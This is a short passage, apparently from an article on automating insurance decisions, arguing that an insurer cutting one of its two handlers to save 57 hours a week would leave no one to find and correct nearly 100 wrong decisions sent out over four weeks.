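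During those four weeks, the insurer would still send out almost 100 wrong decisions. It would have to find and correct them, and it would need someone to resume the reviews. If it had let one of its two handlers go because it was saving 57 hours a week, the other would have no time for this work.
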